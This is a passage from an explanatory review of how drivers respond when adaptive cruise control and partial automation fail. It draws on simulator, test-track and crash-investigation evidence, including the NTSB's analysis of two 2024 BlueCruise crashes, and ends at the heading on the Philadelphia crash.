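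It is harder to say which explanation is right. The reduced-weight model fitted the data better, scoring 260.4 against 266.4 on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra adjustable settings (lower is better). But the researchers had to refit *k* to the silent failures to get that result. The prediction model gave the right average delay using only the settings from the cruise control drive, which is a more demanding test. It fitted worse mainly because it predicted too little variation between drivers. That may be because it assumes, for simplicity, that every driver knows exactly how the system behaves, when real drivers' expectations presumably differ.

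The reduced-weight model also predicts that the delay shrinks noticeably as the van brakes harder. The data showed a trend in that direction, but it was not statistically significant.

When the researchers asked afterwards what had first alerted drivers to a failure, 27 of the 49 said the car had not braked as they expected. Another 12 said they had got too close to the van or approached it too fast. These answers support the prediction model, though people are not always good at reconstructing what made them act. Nine drivers said they had not noticed either of the two failures.

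Twenty-five minutes is a short time for drivers to lose arousal, and the researchers did not measure arousal. They also did not analyze where drivers were looking, so some drivers may have braked late because they had stopped monitoring the road. Before the first failure, drivers had seen the system handle only two braking events. If complacency requires a long record of reliable performance, it probably does not explain most of the delay.

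The experiment may well underestimate the delay in ordinary driving. The van braked every few minutes, always where the road had narrowed to one lane, and every driver had already braked for it repeatedly while using ordinary cruise control. A driver who has gone weeks without needing to brake would be less prepared.

### When the car gives a warning

In many situations that adaptive cruise control cannot handle, it detects the vehicle ahead, starts braking, and alerts the driver because it cannot brake hard enough.

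Lee, McGehee and colleagues studied this case for NHTSA in *Rear-End Crash Avoidance System (RECAS) Algorithms and Alerting Strategies* (2008). Sixty drivers aged 30 to 50 spent 35 minutes on a simulated motorway at 65 mph (105 km/h). Forty-eight had adaptive cruise control, which could brake at no more than 0.25 g. These drivers all got a dashboard icon, along with one of four alerts for each group of 12: a tone, a vibrating seat, a brief pulse of the brakes, or all three at once. The other 12 drivers controlled their own speed and got the icon and tone.

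Drivers had to do a side task 62 times during the drive, pressing a button and counting how often the digit 4 appeared in a rapid sequence. Some of these presses also triggered an event on the road. Two events were severe, requiring more than 0.6 g of braking. In one, the vehicle ahead braked hard, and in the other it changed lanes, revealing a much slower vehicle.

Adaptive cruise control did not generally slow drivers' braking in the severe events. Only the group that got all three alerts at once responded significantly later than drivers without the system, perhaps because so many signals together confused them. Even so, that group's minimum time to collision was no shorter than the other groups'. Only four crashes occurred in the experiment, and they were not concentrated in any one group.

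Drivers with the system also intervened about as often as drivers without it, including in milder events that the car could have handled alone. They looked at the side task no more than the others did. But with only 12 people in each group, Lee and colleagues could have missed a modest delay.

The reported response times start at the warning, which makes the slower of the two responses look faster. Drivers braked 0.58 s after the warning when a slow vehicle came into view, and 1.23 s after it when the vehicle ahead braked. But the warning sounded 1.7 s into the first event and only 0.7 s into the second. Drivers therefore braked about 2.3 s after the start of the first event and 1.9 s after the start of the second.

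The car's own braking may have helped as much as the alert. The braking began about 0.3 s after the start of each event, well before the warning, and drivers could feel it because the simulator moved. Lee and colleagues suggest that this drew distracted drivers' attention back to driving, and that simulators without motion may exaggerate how slowly drivers respond.

The study did not include a condition without a warning because such a system would not have met the relevant standards. In earlier research it cites, drivers did far worse when the system failed without an alert. About a third of drivers in one simulator study failed to take control. In another, more than a quarter did not intervene when a faulty sensor made the car accelerate into the vehicle ahead.

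### Automatic braking can help and still slow the driver

A second US government experiment suggests that stronger braking by the car can worsen the driver's response while still preventing crashes.

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control Human Factors Study* (2016) examines cars that exchange data by radio, so that each can respond to braking its driver cannot yet see. In a moving-base simulator, 112 people each drove in a line of such cars at 70 mph (113 km/h) with gaps of 1.1 s. A car overturned far ahead, out of sight. The car directly in front of the participant braked at 0.4 g, then a second later at 1 g, close to the limit of tyre grip.

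The participants' cars differed in how hard they braked and whether they sounded an alarm. Response time was the time from when the first car in the line braked until the participant braked or steered.

| Participant's car | Alarm | Crashed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed at 0.2 g (ordinary adaptive cruise control) | No | 15 of 28 | Intermediate |
| Did not slow | Yes | 15 of 28 | Fastest |
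| Braked at 0.4 g | No | 14 of 28 | Slowest, and three people never responded |
| Braked at 0.4 g | Yes | 4 of 28 | Intermediate |

Only the combination of alarm and strong braking prevented crashes. Drivers who got an alarm but no braking responded fastest, yet more than half of them crashed because, with a gap of 1.1 s, too much time had passed before they acted. Drivers with both features responded more slowly but had an average of almost 0.6 s to spare.

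The car's braking slowed drivers' responses with or without an alarm. FHWA suggests that overtrust may explain this. Drivers who felt their car braking firmly may have assumed until too late that it had the situation under control, whereas braking at 0.2 g was more obviously inadequate.

Looming is a simpler explanation for much of the delay. A car that brakes at 0.4 g behind another doing the same does not close in on it for the first second. Two seconds after the braking began, looming would have been about 0.2 per second for drivers whose cars braked at 0.4 g, 0.4 per second for those whose cars braked at 0.2 g and 0.6 per second for those whose cars did not slow. Even if drivers trusted all three systems equally, those who saw more looming should therefore generally have responded sooner. The three drivers who never responded are harder to explain unless they were relying on the car to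 handle the emergency.

FHWA's first experiment in the series included 11 people who drove without any cruise control. Five of them crashed, compared with one of the 12 drivers who had both the alarm and the braking. The manual drivers used a display to judge their gap, which may have distracted them slightly. However, users of ordinary adaptive cruise control also had a high crash rate in the later experiment, which suggests that the display was not the main cause.

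### Feeling the car slow down

Evidence from real roads supports the idea that a car's own deceleration makes drivers look up. In *Drivers anticipate lead-vehicle conflicts during automated longitudinal control*, Morando, Victor and Dozza (2016) used recordings from Volvo cars in western Sweden. They found 125 usable cases, involving 43 drivers, in which a collision warning sounded while adaptive cruise control was on. In 87 cases the car was closing in on a vehicle ahead, and in the other 38 the warning was a false alarm.

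During normal car-following, drivers looked at the road ahead about 78% of the time. In the last two seconds before a genuine warning, this share rose from 80.7% to 95.4%, so nearly all drivers were already looking ahead when the warning sounded. Before false alarms, the share did not rise in this way, and it reached 97.4% only after the alarm.

Something other than the warning must have made drivers look up. Morando and colleagues considered three signals:

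- **Deceleration.** The car's slowing reached about 0.2 m/s², roughly the smallest deceleration people can feel, between 2.5 and 2 s before the warning. That is when drivers began to look up.
- **Looming.** For someone glancing slightly away from the road, such as at the speedometer, the growth of the image became noticeable only about 1 s before the warning.
- **Brake lights.** In a typical case they came on about 2 s before the warning, so they may have contributed. But most of the events happened in clear daylight, when brake lights are hard to notice out of the corner of the eye.

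The timing suggests that deceleration was the first signal and that looming then kept drivers' eyes on the road. It doesn't prove this, because the three signals nearly always came together and nobody varied them separately.

The recordings include only cases in which adaptive cruise control was still on when the warning sounded. Pressing the brake switches it off, so drivers who looked up and braked early are excluded. Most of the remaining drivers had seen the vehicle ahead but had not yet acted. Morando and colleagues suggest that they trusted the system to cope, expected the other vehicle to speed up again, or didn't want the trouble of switching the system back on. On average, deceleration peaked at about 3.5 m/s² one second after the warning, which is firm braking but well short of an emergency stop.

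The volunteers were all Volvo employees, who may have understood the system better than most owners. One researcher coded all the glances, and no one else checked the coding.

This result is less reassuring for silent failures. A car that has not detected the hazard does not slow down, so the driver cannot feel the deceleration that seems to be the most effective signal. This may explain why Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a long delay even in a simulator that moved, where drivers had to notice that the car was not slowing down.

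### A junction where automation made no difference

Floreano and Niro's master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Drivers' response in an intersection scenario during manual and automated driving* (2018), found no delay even though the system failed to detect a hazard in time. They analysed a 2012 experiment in which 31 people, 21 of them regular users of adaptive cruise control, drove in a moving-base simulator. At a junction, a car waiting on the right suddenly pulled out behind the vehicle the participant was following.

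Among drivers who braked, those driving manually did so an average of 1.05 s after the car started to move, compared with 0.84 s for those using adaptive cruise control. The difference was not statistically significant. Average times were similar for manual drivers whose task was to follow the vehicle ahead (0.95 s) and for drivers using a system that also steered (0.94 s).

Participants using adaptive cruise control faced a more urgent situation. The car pulled out when they were 2.4 s from the junction, compared with an average of 3.2 s for manual drivers, who chose their own gap. Manual drivers who were closer to the junction responded faster, so the greater urgency could have hidden a delay caused by automation. Floreano and Niro judge that the small difference would disappear at equal distances, which would still show no delay among drivers who braked.

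However, the averages leave out the six of 28 drivers who did nothing when using adaptive cruise control. The system braked about 1.7 s after the other car pulled out, when these drivers were only about 10 m from the junction, and they would probably have crashed on a real road. The researchers also excluded manual drivers who had slowed for the junction before the other car moved. The comparison therefore omits the least responsive drivers using adaptive cruise control and some of the most cautious manual drivers.

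Some participants may have failed to respond because they had learned that they could safely ignore the other car, rather than because they were complacent. The car accelerated at an impossible 12.8 m/s² so that nobody could hit it, and participants met the junction up to four times. Across both automated systems, there were 12 cases of no response. Ten happened on the third or fourth encounter and none on the first.

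### Why the results differ

In another event in the same 2012 experiment, a car cut in front of the participant from the next lane and the system did not recognise it in time. Here automation seemed to delay braking a great deal. Floreano and Niro report that an earlier analysis found drivers braked after about 1.35 s when driving manually and after 3 to 3.5 s with automation. The participants were largely the same people who showed no delay at the junction, so a general loss of alertness under automation cannot easily explain both results.

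A more likely explanation is that drivers expected adaptive cruise control to handle a vehicle moving into their lane but not a car shooting out of a side road. The system normally follows vehicles that move into the lane, so it is reasonable to wait a moment to see whether it will slow the car. It doesn't normally handle cars emerging from side roads. The junction event was also so sudden that drivers had little time to wait, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of trust from that of urgency. In the van experiment, trust and low urgency both favoured a delay, because the system had just handled the same kind of braking and the gap closed gradually.

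The other main difference is whether the car gave the driver any sign that something was wrong. Lee and colleagues found little or no delay when a car that could not brake hard enough both slowed down and sounded an alert. Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues found a long delay when the car did neither. FHWA's drivers fell between these cases. Their cars braked but sounded no alarm, which could make the emergency look less urgent than it was.

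Experience can shorten the delay, whereas complacency alone would be expected to lengthen it with use. In the cut-in event, regular users of adaptive cruise control braked about half a second sooner than novices. Paula and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers who know a system's limits from experience can brake about as fast as manual drivers. Regular users have probably seen the system miss a car cutting in and learned not to wait for it. They have much less chance to learn this about a failure they have never met, such as the Mach-E's failure to slow for a stopped car.

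## Do drivers respond in time when the car also steers?

Drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to steer, which gives them a reason to watch the road. Partial automation removes that reason by steering for them. When researchers let a partially automated car drive towards an obstacle on a test track, most drivers steered around it in time, but 15% in one experiment and 28% in another hit it. Nearly all of the drivers who crashed were looking at the obstacle.

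### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

The higher figure comes from Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. Their 106 drivers were Volvo employees whose work did not involve developing automation. Each supervised a modified Volvo XC90 on a rural test track in Sweden. The car steered itself almost perfectly for 30 minutes while following a robot-controlled car at up to 70 km/h. The lead car then swerved around an inflatable car or a full garbage bag, leaving the driver about 3 s to act. The obstacle had been briefly visible more than 10 s earlier, as the cars went through a curve.

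The researchers told the first 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole trip, but that they should supervise it. Their car braked automatically at a time to collision of 2.0 s, so nobody could crash. Only six drivers steered, five of them after the car had started to brake. During the half-hour drive, 11 drivers looked away or closed their eyes for more than 8 s at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. These results are weak evidence about drivers who know they are responsible, because the instructions came close to telling this group to trust the car.

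For the other 76 drivers, the car neither braked nor gave a warning, and the researchers made the driver's responsibility much clearer. Sixteen drivers read a two-page manual about this responsibility. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in most cases between a day and two weeks before the drive. The training covered obstacles the car would not detect and explained that the driver would have to brake or steer. All 76 also got reminders to look at the road, for example after looking away for more than 3.4 s. Half of the trained drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

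| Preparation | Hands-on-wheel rule | Obstacle | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Garbage bag | 5 of 16 |
| Training | No | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | No | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Garbage bag | 4 of 15 |
| Training | Yes | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

In total, 21 of the 76 drivers crashed. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. With a sample of this size, the result is compatible with a true crash rate between about 19% and 39%.

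The reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. Between 15 and 10 s before the obstacle, drivers who got them looked ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% for the first 30 drivers. In the group that had read the manual, the five who crashed looked ahead throughout the last 5 s, but none touched the wheel in the last 15 s. All 11 who avoided the bag had taken hold of the wheel by the end.

Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed said they had not noticed the obstacle until the car in front swerved, although they had looked at it earlier. Inattentional blindness could explain this, but it is a less likely explanation for the last 3 s, when the obstacle was in plain view and many drivers were waiting to see what the car would do. One of them recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this." Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers were paying attention but made the wrong prediction.

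Some drivers may not have minded hitting the obstacle. Two of the five who hit the bag after reading the manual said they had decided not to intervene, and some drivers said a crash in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous. If that were the main reason, we might expect fewer crashes with an obstacle that looked like a car. But eight of the 30 trained drivers who met the inflatable car crashed, the same number as among the 30 who met the bag.

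### Drivers who trusted the car acted later

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, went back to the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed each step of their response. They measured times in seconds before the car reached the obstacle, so a larger number means an earlier response. They counted drivers who never steered as 0 s, which avoids a problem in several earlier studies, whose averages left out the people who did nothing.

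After the drive, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. The table gives median times and omits four drivers whose ratings were in the middle of the scale, none of whom crashed.

| | High trust (46 drivers) | Low trust (26 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| First visible surprise | 7.6 s before the obstacle | 7.3 s before |
| Hands on wheel, if not there already | 1.2 s before | 2.4 s before |
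| Started steering | 1.1 s before | 1.9 s before |
| Crashed | 21 | 0 |

Both groups showed surprise at about the same time, but the drivers with high trust steered 0.8 s later. Their delay came between noticing and acting, so a wrong prediction of what the car would do explains it better than poor monitoring.

A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, also found that drivers using partial automation began to avoid three hazards significantly later than manual drivers did, and came closer to hitting them. It found only one difference in when drivers first looked at a hazard, which the researchers suspect was due to chance.

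However, poor monitoring seems to have contributed to the crashes on the track. Just before the obstacle came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking ahead about 70% of the time, compared with 86% for the others. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite an analysis of glances over the whole half hour, in which 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road. Among drivers with high trust, those who crashed tended to show surprise later than the 25 who avoided the obstacle, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Trust may therefore have made some drivers watch the road less as well as wait longer to respond.

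Drivers rated their trust after they knew how the event had ended, which may have biased the ratings. A driver who hit the obstacle may cite trust as an excuse, while one who had to steer around it because the car did nothing may remember trusting the car less than they actually had.

### Does holding the wheel help?

In this situation, the hands-on-wheel rule had no detectable benefit. Nine of the 30 trained drivers with the rule crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without it. Drivers with the rule already had hold of the wheel but, if anything, started to steer slightly later, at 1.3 s before the obstacle compared with 1.6 s for those without it. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect, since the results are compatible with a true reduction in the crash rate of as much as 15 percentage points.

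Paula and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.3 s for moving the hands to the wheel, which adds little to the response time of a driver who spends a second deciding whether to act.

It matters more when the car itself suddenly goes off course. In a simulator study by Paula and colleagues, 32 people supervised a car that ran wide in a bend on a country road, as real cars had done in the team's road tests. Drivers took 1.18 to 1.74 s to steer, including the time to get their hands to the wheel, compared with what Paula and colleagues give as the normal range of 0.6 to 1.2 s for a manual driver in an urgent, surprising event. All 32 ended up in the oncoming lane. A driver already gripping the wheel may resist a wrong movement almost by reflex, whereas steering around an obstacle takes a decision.

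### Autopilot compared with manual driving

Victor and colleagues had no group of manual drivers, so their crash rate alone cannot show how much of the problem was due to automation. Wiggerich, in *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments*, compared driving with and without automation in a car on general sale. Wiggerich, of Germany's federal highway research institute (BASt), wanted a standard test of whether drivers stay engaged.

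On a closed track, 39 people with no practical experience of driver assistance drove a Tesla Model 3 behind another car for about 30 minutes at up to 60 km/h. Twenty used Autopilot, with their hands on the wheel as Tesla required, and 19 drove manually. Then the car in front changed lanes about 15 m before a stationary dummy car. The dummy had been visible for at least 10 s because of the bend in the track, but Autopilot did not respond to it in time.

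| | Autopilot | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the dummy | 3 of 20 | 0 of 19 |
| Average minimum time to collision | 1.26 s | 3.79 s |
| Drivers who got closer than 1 s | About half | None |

The crash figures are weak evidence by themselves. If three crashes were spread at random among the 39 drivers, all three would be in the Autopilot group about one time in eight. The difference in minimum time to collision, however, is much too large to be due to chance.

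All the drivers had their eyes on the road. But many manual drivers slowed down when the dummy first came into view, 5 to 10 s ahead, and some changed lanes before the car in front did. Autopilot drivers rarely did either. Most waited for the car to handle the situation or warn them. Wiggerich suggests that the controls discouraged caution, because touching the brake switches the system off and lengthening the gap requires pressing a button several times.

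The gap between the cars probably explains part of the difference. Wiggerich set Autopilot to its shortest following distance, while manual drivers chose their own. The car in front swerved about 1 s before it would have hit the dummy, so a driver following 1 s behind had about 2 s left, and a driver following 2 s behind had about 3 s. A manual driver who had to follow as closely as Autopilot did might have come much nearer to a crash. The failure was also not completely silent, because the Tesla's collision warning and automatic emergency braking were active and came on late if the driver had not reacted. They could not prevent a collision, but they may have helped some drivers.

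Wiggerich used a pass criterion from an industry code of practice, which requires all 20 drivers in a sample to avoid the crash. If only 85% of all drivers could avoid it, a sample of 20 would pass about 4% of the time. Autopilot failed this test but passed another that required an average minimum time to collision above 1 s. One very cautious driver, at 6.3 s, had raised the average. Wiggerich therefore doubts that an average is a useful measure here, since it can look safe when half of the drivers were not.

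### When the car brakes for no reason

A backup driver may also have to override false emergency braking, which can cause a rear-end crash if someone is following closely. The driver can cancel it only by pressing the accelerator. Paula and colleagues exposed their 32 simulator drivers to one false braking event while partial automation was on, and 25 could not override it. Half of the 32 had received the information in a real owner's manual, but at least nine of those 16 still failed, since only seven drivers succeeded overall.

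Complacency is not an obvious explanation. When a car brakes hard, drivers naturally assume it has detected something, and a driver who accelerates without checking could hit it. Checking takes time, and at an illustrative deceleration of 6 m/s², a car loses 32 km/h in 1.5 s. By the time a careful driver is sure the road is clear, a vehicle behind may already be dangerously close.

All 32 drivers had partial automation on, so the experiment cannot show whether supervising the car made them worse at overriding it. It is better evidence that few drivers can do what is legally expected of them than that automation slows them.

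### When the car gives notice

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) repeated the Volvo experiment with one major change. Before the obstacle appeared, the car now told drivers to take over. Until then, they did not have to supervise it and could read or use a phone or tablet. An experimenter hidden in the back seat was driving, although participants believed the car was driving itself.

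The takeover request was a tone with a message on the instrument panel. It came either 9 s or 18 s before the car would reach an inflatable car in the lane. To take over, drivers had to hold down two buttons on the wheel for 0.6 s. A third group used adaptive cruise control, steered manually and got no notice. No driver in any group crashed.

| | Cruise control | Request at 9 s | Request at 18 s |
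|---|---|---|---|
| Request to hands on wheel | – | 2.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Request to automation off | – | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Started steering | 2.8 s before the obstacle | 2.5 s before | 3.2 s before |
| Saw the obstacle before the car in front swerved | 15 of 15 | 6 of 17 | 12 of 16 |

Trained drivers who supervised partial automation steered only 1.3 to 1.6 s before the obstacle, more than a second later than the cruise control group. Compared with that group, drivers who got the 9 s request steered about 0.3 s later, and those who got the 18 s request steered earlier. These differences are approximate because they compare separate experiments and mix medians with averages. But eight of 30 drivers hit the inflatable car under partial automation and none of 33 did after a request, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in 500 times.

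Most drivers who got the late request had not seen the obstacle before the last 3 s, and they all avoided it. Most of those who crashed under partial automation had been looking at the road for longer. Knowing who had to act seems to have mattered more than seeing the hazard early. All but one of the 33 drivers said afterwards that they had understood they needed to act.

The request can't fully explain why drivers avoided the obstacle, because the cruise control group also avoided it without receiving one. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that these drivers had no reason to expect cruise control to steer around the obstacle, since it never steers. They were already steering and had no doubt that this was their responsibility.

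Some drivers were much slower than average. Three of the 16 people who got the early request took about 10 s or more to switch the automation off. Two had trouble with the buttons, and the third had both feet up on the seat and was holding a phone and a notebook. With only 9 s, they would probably have acted too late or crashed, so the late-request group's perfect record may be partly luck.

### How long does taking over take?

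Takeover time usually runs from the request until the driver switches the automation off by braking, steering or pressing a button. The driver may still have done nothing about the hazard by then, so takeover time is not a brake response time. A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues covered 129 studies. *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) reports its overall average as 2.72 s, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s, so the overall average is a poor guide to any particular situation. Takeover time depended on factors including how early the request came, whether drivers had practised and whether they were holding something.

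Drivers also take over more slowly when they have more time. A review by McDonald and colleagues estimated that each extra second of notice adds 0.27 s to the takeover time. At that rate, the drivers on the Volvo track with 18 s of notice should have needed 2.4 s more than those with 9 s, but they needed only about 0.6 s more. In most of the reviewed studies, the hazard was already visible when the request came, and drivers could switch the automation off by braking or steering. Those with plenty of time could watch the situation before doing either. On the Volvo track, drivers had to press the buttons first, and no hazard was visible yet.

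Simulator studies often find worse results, perhaps because of when the request to take over comes relative to the hazard. In a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues, the request came 5 or 7 s before a hazard, and drivers using automation started to steer about 0.9 or 1.5 s closer to it than manual drivers did. In those few seconds they had to put down what they were doing, find the wheel and deal with the hazard, while manual drivers only had to deal with the hazard.

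*Automation Aftereffects* tested whether a longer period of automation makes drivers slower to take over. Seventeen people played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself for either 4.5 or 14 minutes. They then got a request to take over 9 to 11 s before reaching a mock roadworks zone marked with cones. On average, they took over in 2.9 s after the short period and 3.5 s after the long one. Much of the difference came from four people who, after the long period, released the takeover buttons too soon and had to try again. Without them, the average after the long period was 3.1 s.

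After taking over, these drivers started to steer slightly earlier than they had when driving manually, and nobody hit a cone, but they drove through the zone a little faster. They had already driven through the cones in practice, so they knew what to expect, and 14 minutes of automation is short compared with a motorway journey. Two simulator studies that Pipkorn and colleagues cite, with automation periods of 50 minutes and an hour, found worse driving after longer automation.

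### Why a silent failure leaves so little time

A takeover request gets the driver ready before the emergency starts. By the time the obstacle appeared on the Volvo track, drivers had their hands on the wheel, the automation was off, and they no longer predicted that the car would act. In the accumulation model, all the looming then counted as evidence that they needed to respond.

In a silent failure, the driver can tell that the car won't act only when it doesn't act at the usual time. Suppose the car normally brakes for obstacles at a time to collision of 2.0 s, as it did for the first 30 drivers in the Volvo study. Until then, the driver can't tell whether the system has detected the obstacle. If the driver needs another second to notice that the car isn't braking and respond, 1.0 s remains.

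At 70 km/h, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² must be braking fully by a time to collision of 1.2 s, or 1.5 s including the time the brakes need to engage. Swerving can start later, because moving 1.5 m sideways at 5 m/s² takes about 0.8 s at any speed. A driver can safely wait for the car to act only if the car normally acts at a time to collision longer than the driver's response time plus the time needed to brake or swerve. With a response time of 1.0 s, that sum is 2.5 s for braking and 1.8 s for steering, so a driver who waits until 2.0 s can still swerve but can no longer stop.

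If the system normally braked earlier, a driver waiting for it to brake would have more time to respond when it didn't. Designers who delay automatic braking to avoid false alarms also leave drivers less time to notice that the car hasn't braked.

Drivers are often right to wait when the car can avoid an obstacle itself. In *Do you trust me?* (2023), researchers from Virginia Tech and Ford simulated a Level 3 car that braked or swerved for a cardboard box at about 72 km/h. Only two of the 34 drivers with usable video intervened. The researchers had told them they did not need to watch the road, and the car avoided the box without their help. Intervening might have disrupted a successful manoeuvre. The drivers who crashed in the Volvo study waited in much the same way, but their car was not going to avoid the obstacle.

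Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, uses the term "silent failure" only when a system fails at something it was designed to do. If the manual lists an obstacle as undetectable, failing to detect it is a system limit instead. The distinction matters for deciding who is at fault, but the driver gets no extra time in either case, because the car does nothing.

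Designers also cannot provide a takeover request before every failure, because a car cannot warn of an obstacle its sensors have missed, such as a garbage bag. At 70 km/h, a car travels 175 m in 9 s and 350 m in 18 s. The researchers could warn drivers that far ahead because they had placed the obstacle themselves. A real car might learn of roadworks or the end of an approved road that early from a map or by radio from other vehicles.

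### From the test track to the road

These experiments mostly measured steering, and the escape lane was always empty. None of the 21 drivers who crashed in the Volvo study braked, and only six of the 55 who avoided the obstacle did. Traffic in the next lane would have made many of the successful swerves impossible. The median driver with high trust steered 1.1 s before reaching the obstacle. A driver who braked at that moment instead would have hit the obstacle at about 41 km/h. The crash rates may therefore understate the danger on a busy road.

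Other features of the track experiments probably raised the crash rates. The Volvo drivers had a safety driver in the car, and the researchers had described the study as being about "autonomous driving", so some participants may reasonably have assumed that someone else would step in. This problem is worse in simulators, because nobody can get hurt, and Pipkorn argues that simulators have made the effects of automation look more severe than they are. Her own track studies support this for cars that request a takeover. But drivers also crashed on the track when the automation failed silently, so those crashes are not limited to simulators.

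Each driver also met the obstacle only once, so the experiments cannot show whether a driver who crashed would crash again. The 16 Volvo drivers who had read the manual did experience an earlier failure, when their car slowly drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive. Six of them did nothing, and after 8 to 18 s the car steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. With adaptive cruise control, one silent failure had made drivers respond faster to the next, but both failures were the same and the car never recovered without help. Drivers who did nothing during the drift may have learned that the car corrects itself.

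The Volvo's software followed the road more precisely than most systems on sale at the time, and Pipkorn and colleagues expect drivers to trust a less precise car less. But so few people took part that the 15% crash rate with a production Tesla is compatible with the 28% in the Volvo. On a well-marked motorway, a production system may also go much longer than 30 minutes without a visible mistake, and its owner has not just taken a half-hour course.

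## What do crashes and everyday driving show?

On a test track, researchers choose the obstacle and film the driver, but the participants know they are in an experiment. On ordinary roads, drivers' trust in the automation and the danger they face are real, but the evidence is less complete, and investigators usually have to reconstruct what the driver saw and expected.

The best-documented cases are two crashes eight days apart in 2024. In each, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit a stationary vehicle at more than 70 mph (113 km/h). The crashes killed three people. NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on automation had contributed to both crashes. The table gives the main facts from the NTSB's full investigation.

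| | San Antonio, Texas | Philadelphia, Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 75 mph (120 km/h) | 72 mph (117 km/h) |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Stopped vehicle in view for | About 12 s | About 5 s, or less if traffic blocked the view |
| Alerts for looking away | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Gaze in the last 5 s | Mostly on the central screen | Forward, but probably at a phone |
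| Forward collision warning | Unknown | Requested in the last 0.2 s |
| Braking or steering to avoid the crash | None by driver or car | None by driver or car |
| Alcohol | No signs in the Ford driver | Ford driver well over the legal standard |

The case for overreliance is much stronger in San Antonio.

### The last half-minute in San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of a motorway. Nobody knows why, but its driver, who died, was extremely drunk. The road was straight and lit, so the Honda was visible from about 400 m away. The Ford's driver had bought his car new and driven it almost 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

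The car's driver monitoring system alerted him twice in the last 30 s, each time after he had looked away from the road continuously for 5 or 8 s. The second alert came 8 s before impact, so he must have been looking away since at least 13 s before impact, when the Honda was not yet in view. He probably looked up about 6 s before impact, when the car transmitted its last change in monitoring status. The Honda was then 200 m away, and its image was growing too slowly for the danger to be obvious.

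For the last 5 s, the car recorded his gaze five times a second. The NTSB lists the length of each glance, which gives this sequence:

| Time before impact | Where the driver looked |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Screen |
| 0.2 s to impact | Road |

The glances at the road add up to 1.0 s. Elsewhere the NTSB gives a total of at most 0.4 s, which is closer to the longest single glance than to the sum.

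Only the first of these glances came early enough for the driver to stop. To stop from 120 km/h at 8 m/s², a driver must press the brake about 2.4 s before the car would reach the obstacle. Looming passed 0.2 per second about 5 s before impact. Most of the attentive drivers studied by Markkula and colleagues braked within a second after looming reached that level. A driver who braked 4 s before impact would have stopped more than 50 m short of the Honda.

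The accumulation model may explain why the first glance was not enough. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, a 0.4 s glance at that distance adds only about 0.12 to a total that must reach 0.4, and some of that decays once the driver looks back at the screen. The driver later told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

This is good evidence of complacency in the strict sense. The driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 s, and no sensible weighing of risks and benefits could justify so little monitoring at 120 km/h. Automation also made this behaviour possible, because someone steering by hand could hardly look away for 5 s at a time without drifting out of the lane.

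He might have looked away from the road even without automation, since people also crash while reading navigation screens in ordinary cars. A driver ahead of him, whose car had no cruise control, saw the Honda in time and changed lanes. That shows an attentive driver could avoid the Honda, but in any crash into a stopped vehicle, other drivers have probably already gone around it safely.

The driver probably never recognised that there was an obstacle, whereas most of the people who crashed in the Volvo track experiment watched the obstacle and waited for the car to deal with it.

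### How a glance resets the timer

Ford's monitoring system did not treat the driver as distracted in the last 5 s. It rated him attentive, with medium to high confidence.

The system starts a timer when the driver looks away from the road and gives an alert if the timer reaches 5 s. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the first alert is only a message there, and a chime follows 3 s later. But any look at the road, even one lasting 0.2 s, resets the timer to zero. The San Antonio driver's looks at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 s, so the timer never got close to 5 s.

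In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 s and glance up for 0.2 s, watching the road 4% of the time, and never get an alert. European safety ratings also count glances away that add up over a longer period, so they would be more likely to catch this pattern.

A 0.2 s glance could count as monitoring if people could reliably recognise a hazard that fast. Laboratory studies cited by the NTSB suggest that this depends heavily on how much they expect one. People could detect sudden, obvious hazards after less than half a second of video when half of the road scenes contained a hazard, but they missed 57% of hazards when only 1% of scenes did, which is still more often than drivers encounter a stopped car on a quiet motorway.

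Drivers also respond more slowly after looking away from the road for longer. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, also cited by the NTSB, people driving without automation looked back at the road as a hazard appeared, with about 2.5 s left before a collision. After looks inside the car of more than 1.6 s, drivers took 2.0 s on average to respond and crashed more often. After looks shorter than 1.1 s, they took 1.5 s and nobody crashed. The San Antonio driver's longest look at the screen in the last 5 s was about 1.6 s, but he followed it with a glance of only 0.4 s.

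### Why Philadelphia is weak evidence

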